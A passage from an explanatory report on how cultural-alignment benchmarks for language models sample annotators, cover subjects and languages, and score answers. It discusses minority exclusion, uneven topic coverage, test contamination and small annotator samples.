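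Online recruitment also excluded people without internet access from PRISM, CulturalBench and KorNAT. Rural people are probably underrepresented too, since in many countries internet access, English and higher education are more common in cities. GlobalOpinionQA and PLURAL include some of these people's opinions through national surveys, but nobody asked those respondents to judge a chatbot's answer.

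Minorities are missing from most benchmarks even when their country is included. A review by Wu and colleagues, cited in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that 102 of 105 cultural benchmarks (97.1%) focused on majorities. According to Bagheri Nezhad, the same review found that benchmarks concentrate on dominant languages and national categories, and cover minority views and variation within a country much less.

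Small samples leave minorities out even when nobody intends to. If a group makes up 10% of a country and a team picks five people at random, the chance that none belongs to the group is 59% (0.9⁵). In a national survey of 1,200 people, the team could expect about 120 members of the group, enough to analyze separately.

The scoring can then reward models for ignoring minorities. In the multiple-choice half of the SemEval competition, as in the original BLEnD, only the most common answer counted as correct. A team called Pinetree prompted its models to favour nationally prominent norms wherever regions differ, and it finished third. The instruction suited the competition's scoring, but a chatbot that followed it would answer a family from a region with different customs as if they followed the national ones.

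Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that models affect people who never use them. In their example, a doctor writes clinical notes with a model's help, and the patients, their families and the hospital all have a stake in how well it works. Community Alignment's sample was meant to match each country's users of generative AI, so its target population excluded patients who don't use generative AI themselves.

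Ziems and colleagues also point out that managers and clients often decide which values annotators should apply. A dataset with raters from many countries can therefore still reflect the priorities of the company that wrote their instructions. Ziems and colleagues recommend identifying early the people a model could affect most, and involving them throughout its design.

### Subjects with few questions

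The questions in *CultureForest* are very unevenly spread over its eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions | Average per country |
|---|---|---|
| Etiquette | 1,262 | 23.8 |
| Dates of significance | 1,223 | 23.1 |
| Business culture | 959 | 18.1 |
| Communication | 685 | 12.9 |
| Greetings | 640 | 12.1 |
| Naming | 412 | 7.8 |
| Religion | 131 | 2.5 |
| Family | 66 | 1.2 |

Less than 4% of the questions are labeled as religion or family, though this somewhat understates how often those topics come up. One question labeled as communication is about how a young Afghan man should greet his female cousin at an engagement party, and the answer depends on rules about contact between men and women. But the question covers only which gesture is proper, not what he should do if his family wants him to marry her and he doesn't want to.

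*CultureForest* also selected norms in a way that probably excluded many that people in a country are arguing about. It asked three language models whether it is ever acceptable to violate each norm, and discarded the norm if any model said yes without qualification. Every question also had to include at least one norm that all three models considered strict. This gives the test clear right answers, but it left language models to decide which norms were open to argument.

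BLEnD covers food, sport, work, education, family, and holidays and leisure, but not religion. Its coverage of family is also limited. The instructions told question writers to avoid questions that invite stereotypes, such as "Who usually does the house chores". The rule is reasonable, because a test should not teach models that only women clean. But it also meant the writers had to avoid asking directly how couples divide the housework, which reveals a lot about what people expect of men and women.

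Answers in BLEnD also had to be short and concrete, such as a dish or a time of day. This rules out questions like how much an adult son owes his parents.

CulturalBench has a wider range of subjects, including religion, politics, and dating and marriage, although its agreement rule filters out many contested answers.

The larger collection in *CULTUREMINE* also favors cultural knowledge, but less heavily. More than 100 of its dataset papers deal with cultural knowledge, and just over half as many deal with whether a model behaves in line with a culture's values. Among datasets with images, Chakraborty and colleagues found excellent coverage of food, clothing and landmarks, but much less work on gestures, tone of voice and how people keep a conversation going.

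One reason may be that values are harder to score. Chakraborty and colleagues counted 0.30 new evaluation methods per dataset paper for behaviour in line with values, compared with 0.02 for knowledge about images. They suggest that existing measures often fall short for values, so researchers have to invent new ones. A team testing whether a model recognises a dumpling can use an existing scoring method.

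### Countries, languages and dates as stand-ins

Most of these datasets use a country or a language to stand for a culture. Ousidhoum and colleagues say they did so to keep the work manageable. Their results for Singapore show that a single national score can hide large differences within a country. They recruited separate groups for four of its languages, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched the groups' short answers 85% of the time in English, 81% in Mandarin, 77% in Malay and 65% in Tamil. The model's weaker Tamil may explain part of this 20-point range, and so may differences between groups as small as five people.

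Language is not a safe substitute for country. GPT-4.1 scored only 39% on the Tamil questions for Sri Lanka. Country labels can also suggest broader coverage than the data provides. This version includes Sri Lanka only through its Tamil speakers, although most Sri Lankans speak Sinhala, and India only through Assam, one of its smaller states.

Some datasets merge several countries. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises the benchmark SEAExam for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. It argues that such labels erase differences of class, gender, generation and religion. Developers also can't tell whom a model is failing, because a model that does well for Singapore and badly for rural Thailand may still have an acceptable combined score.

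*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) objects to the whole approach. It argues that researchers treat fixed categories such as nationality and religion as valid stand-ins for culture and call a model culturally aligned if its answers resemble a benchmark, but rarely explain why that benchmark is meaningful. The criticism applies best to sweeping claims that a model "understands" a culture. It is less damaging to modest claims, such as that a model can't name the snacks Moroccan schoolchildren eat, which can be true however culture is defined.

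A dataset also records its answers at one moment, so they can go out of date. Bagheri Nezhad recommends that researchers date and number each version, and check the answers again as norms and public events change. If, for example, 2% of a test's answers went out of date each year, almost 10% would be wrong after five years. A model with perfect current knowledge would then score only about 90%, and a model that had learned the old answers would score higher. The real rate is unknown, and it's probably much lower for wedding food than for attitudes to divorce.

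A second reason to refresh published tests is that models may learn the answers. One team in the SemEval competition scored 100% for China and 97.8% for Ethiopia in Amharic on the original BLEnD questions, which have been public since 2024, but averaged 59.5% on the new languages and places. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some models had been trained on the old questions, and they based their main results on the new ones.

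### What wider recruitment has found

The places added in the SemEval project revealed weaknesses that the original BLEnD could not have shown. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores for some of them. The multiple-choice questions were in English, and each option reflected a different country or region.

| Place | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
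| France | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |
| Egypt | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 61.4% | 54.4% | 89.4% |
| Ireland, in Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Morocco | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |

A test that treated Arabic speakers as one group would have missed the 33-point gap between Egypt and Morocco. The gap shrinks to about 15 points in English, so much of it seems to come from Moroccan Arabic or how the software scores it. In Irish, the model seems to have learned more than it can express. One team reached 48.8% by having models answer in English and then translating the answers, and another reached 54.8% by having several models debate the answers.

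Some of the low scores may come from errors in the automatic marking, as in the original BLEnD. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers, their scores were 18 percentage points higher than the software's. Covering more languages therefore also requires better marking.

The extension of BLEnD broadened the range of people more than the range of subjects, because the organisers translated or adapted existing questions instead of letting the new annotators choose what to ask about. Annotators could reply that a question did not apply to their culture. A Bulgarian, for example, could reject a question about China's Mid-Autumn Festival but could not add one about a Bulgarian holiday.

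Community projects also try to change what the datasets cover. Bagheri Nezhad describes two such projects, HESEIA and SAFARI. Researchers designed HESEIA with schools in Latin America, and in both projects the participants changed which stereotypes, harms and everyday situations the dataset contained. In a third project, DaKultur, native speakers tested models on Danish culture. Machine-translated data was inadequate for the task, while data from native speakers led to answers that Danes found more acceptable and made automatic scores more useful.

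*Global PIQA* (2025) is much broader. It covers 141 language varieties and drew on more than 350 contributors in over 65 countries. The organisers found them through online communities, grassroots groups for languages with little technology, social media and personal contacts. Contributors ranged from undergraduates to professors and, as with CVQA, could become co-authors.

Each example gives a prompt and two possible solutions, one correct. For 136 of the varieties, the teams contributed their own examples instead of translating a shared set. This lets them write about things that matter locally, but makes it hard to compare scores across languages. Guessing also inflates scores more than it would with four options, since a model that can answer 60% of the questions will score about 80% by guessing the rest.

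*Global PIQA* is much better at including languages than at representing their speakers, because it has only about 2.5 contributors per language variety. It also mixes cultural knowledge with reasoning about objects, time and basic facts, so a good score in a language may mainly show that a model can reason in that language. The score does not measure whether the model shares the speakers' values.

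### Is a small sample better than none?

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* names BLEnD among the benchmarks that assume a few annotators can represent a whole group. A map with 33 coloured areas can look like knowledge of 33 cultures, even though some of the areas represent only five people and a professor's contacts. Companies might then treat those places as covered and stop looking for problems there.

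Ousidhoum and colleagues call their data "a useful starting point" and don't claim it is fully representative. They invite others to add regions and more annotators for each place. The extension made it possible to use BLEnD to measure how badly GPT-4.1 did on short answers for Morocco.

How convincing this reply is depends on what the five people are asked. If 95% of a country follows a custom, the chance that fewer than three of five randomly chosen people would report it is about 0.1%. If 60% of a country holds an opinion, the chance that most of the five would hold the opposite one is 32%. Five people are therefore enough to catch a model that gets a near-universal custom wrong, but far too few to measure a country's views on divorce, even if the team could choose them at random, which it usually can't.

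The false impression comes partly from the labels, which are easy to fix. Bagheri Nezhad recommends that benchmark developers report who wrote the items, whether the items are translations, which varieties of a language they use and whether minorities are represented. "Five Irish speakers recruited by an academic" is a less impressive label than "Ireland", but readers can use it to judge how far to trust the score, and the next team can see what to change. Adding five more of the same academic's contacts would make the answers steadier but wouldn't bring in anyone that academic can't reach.
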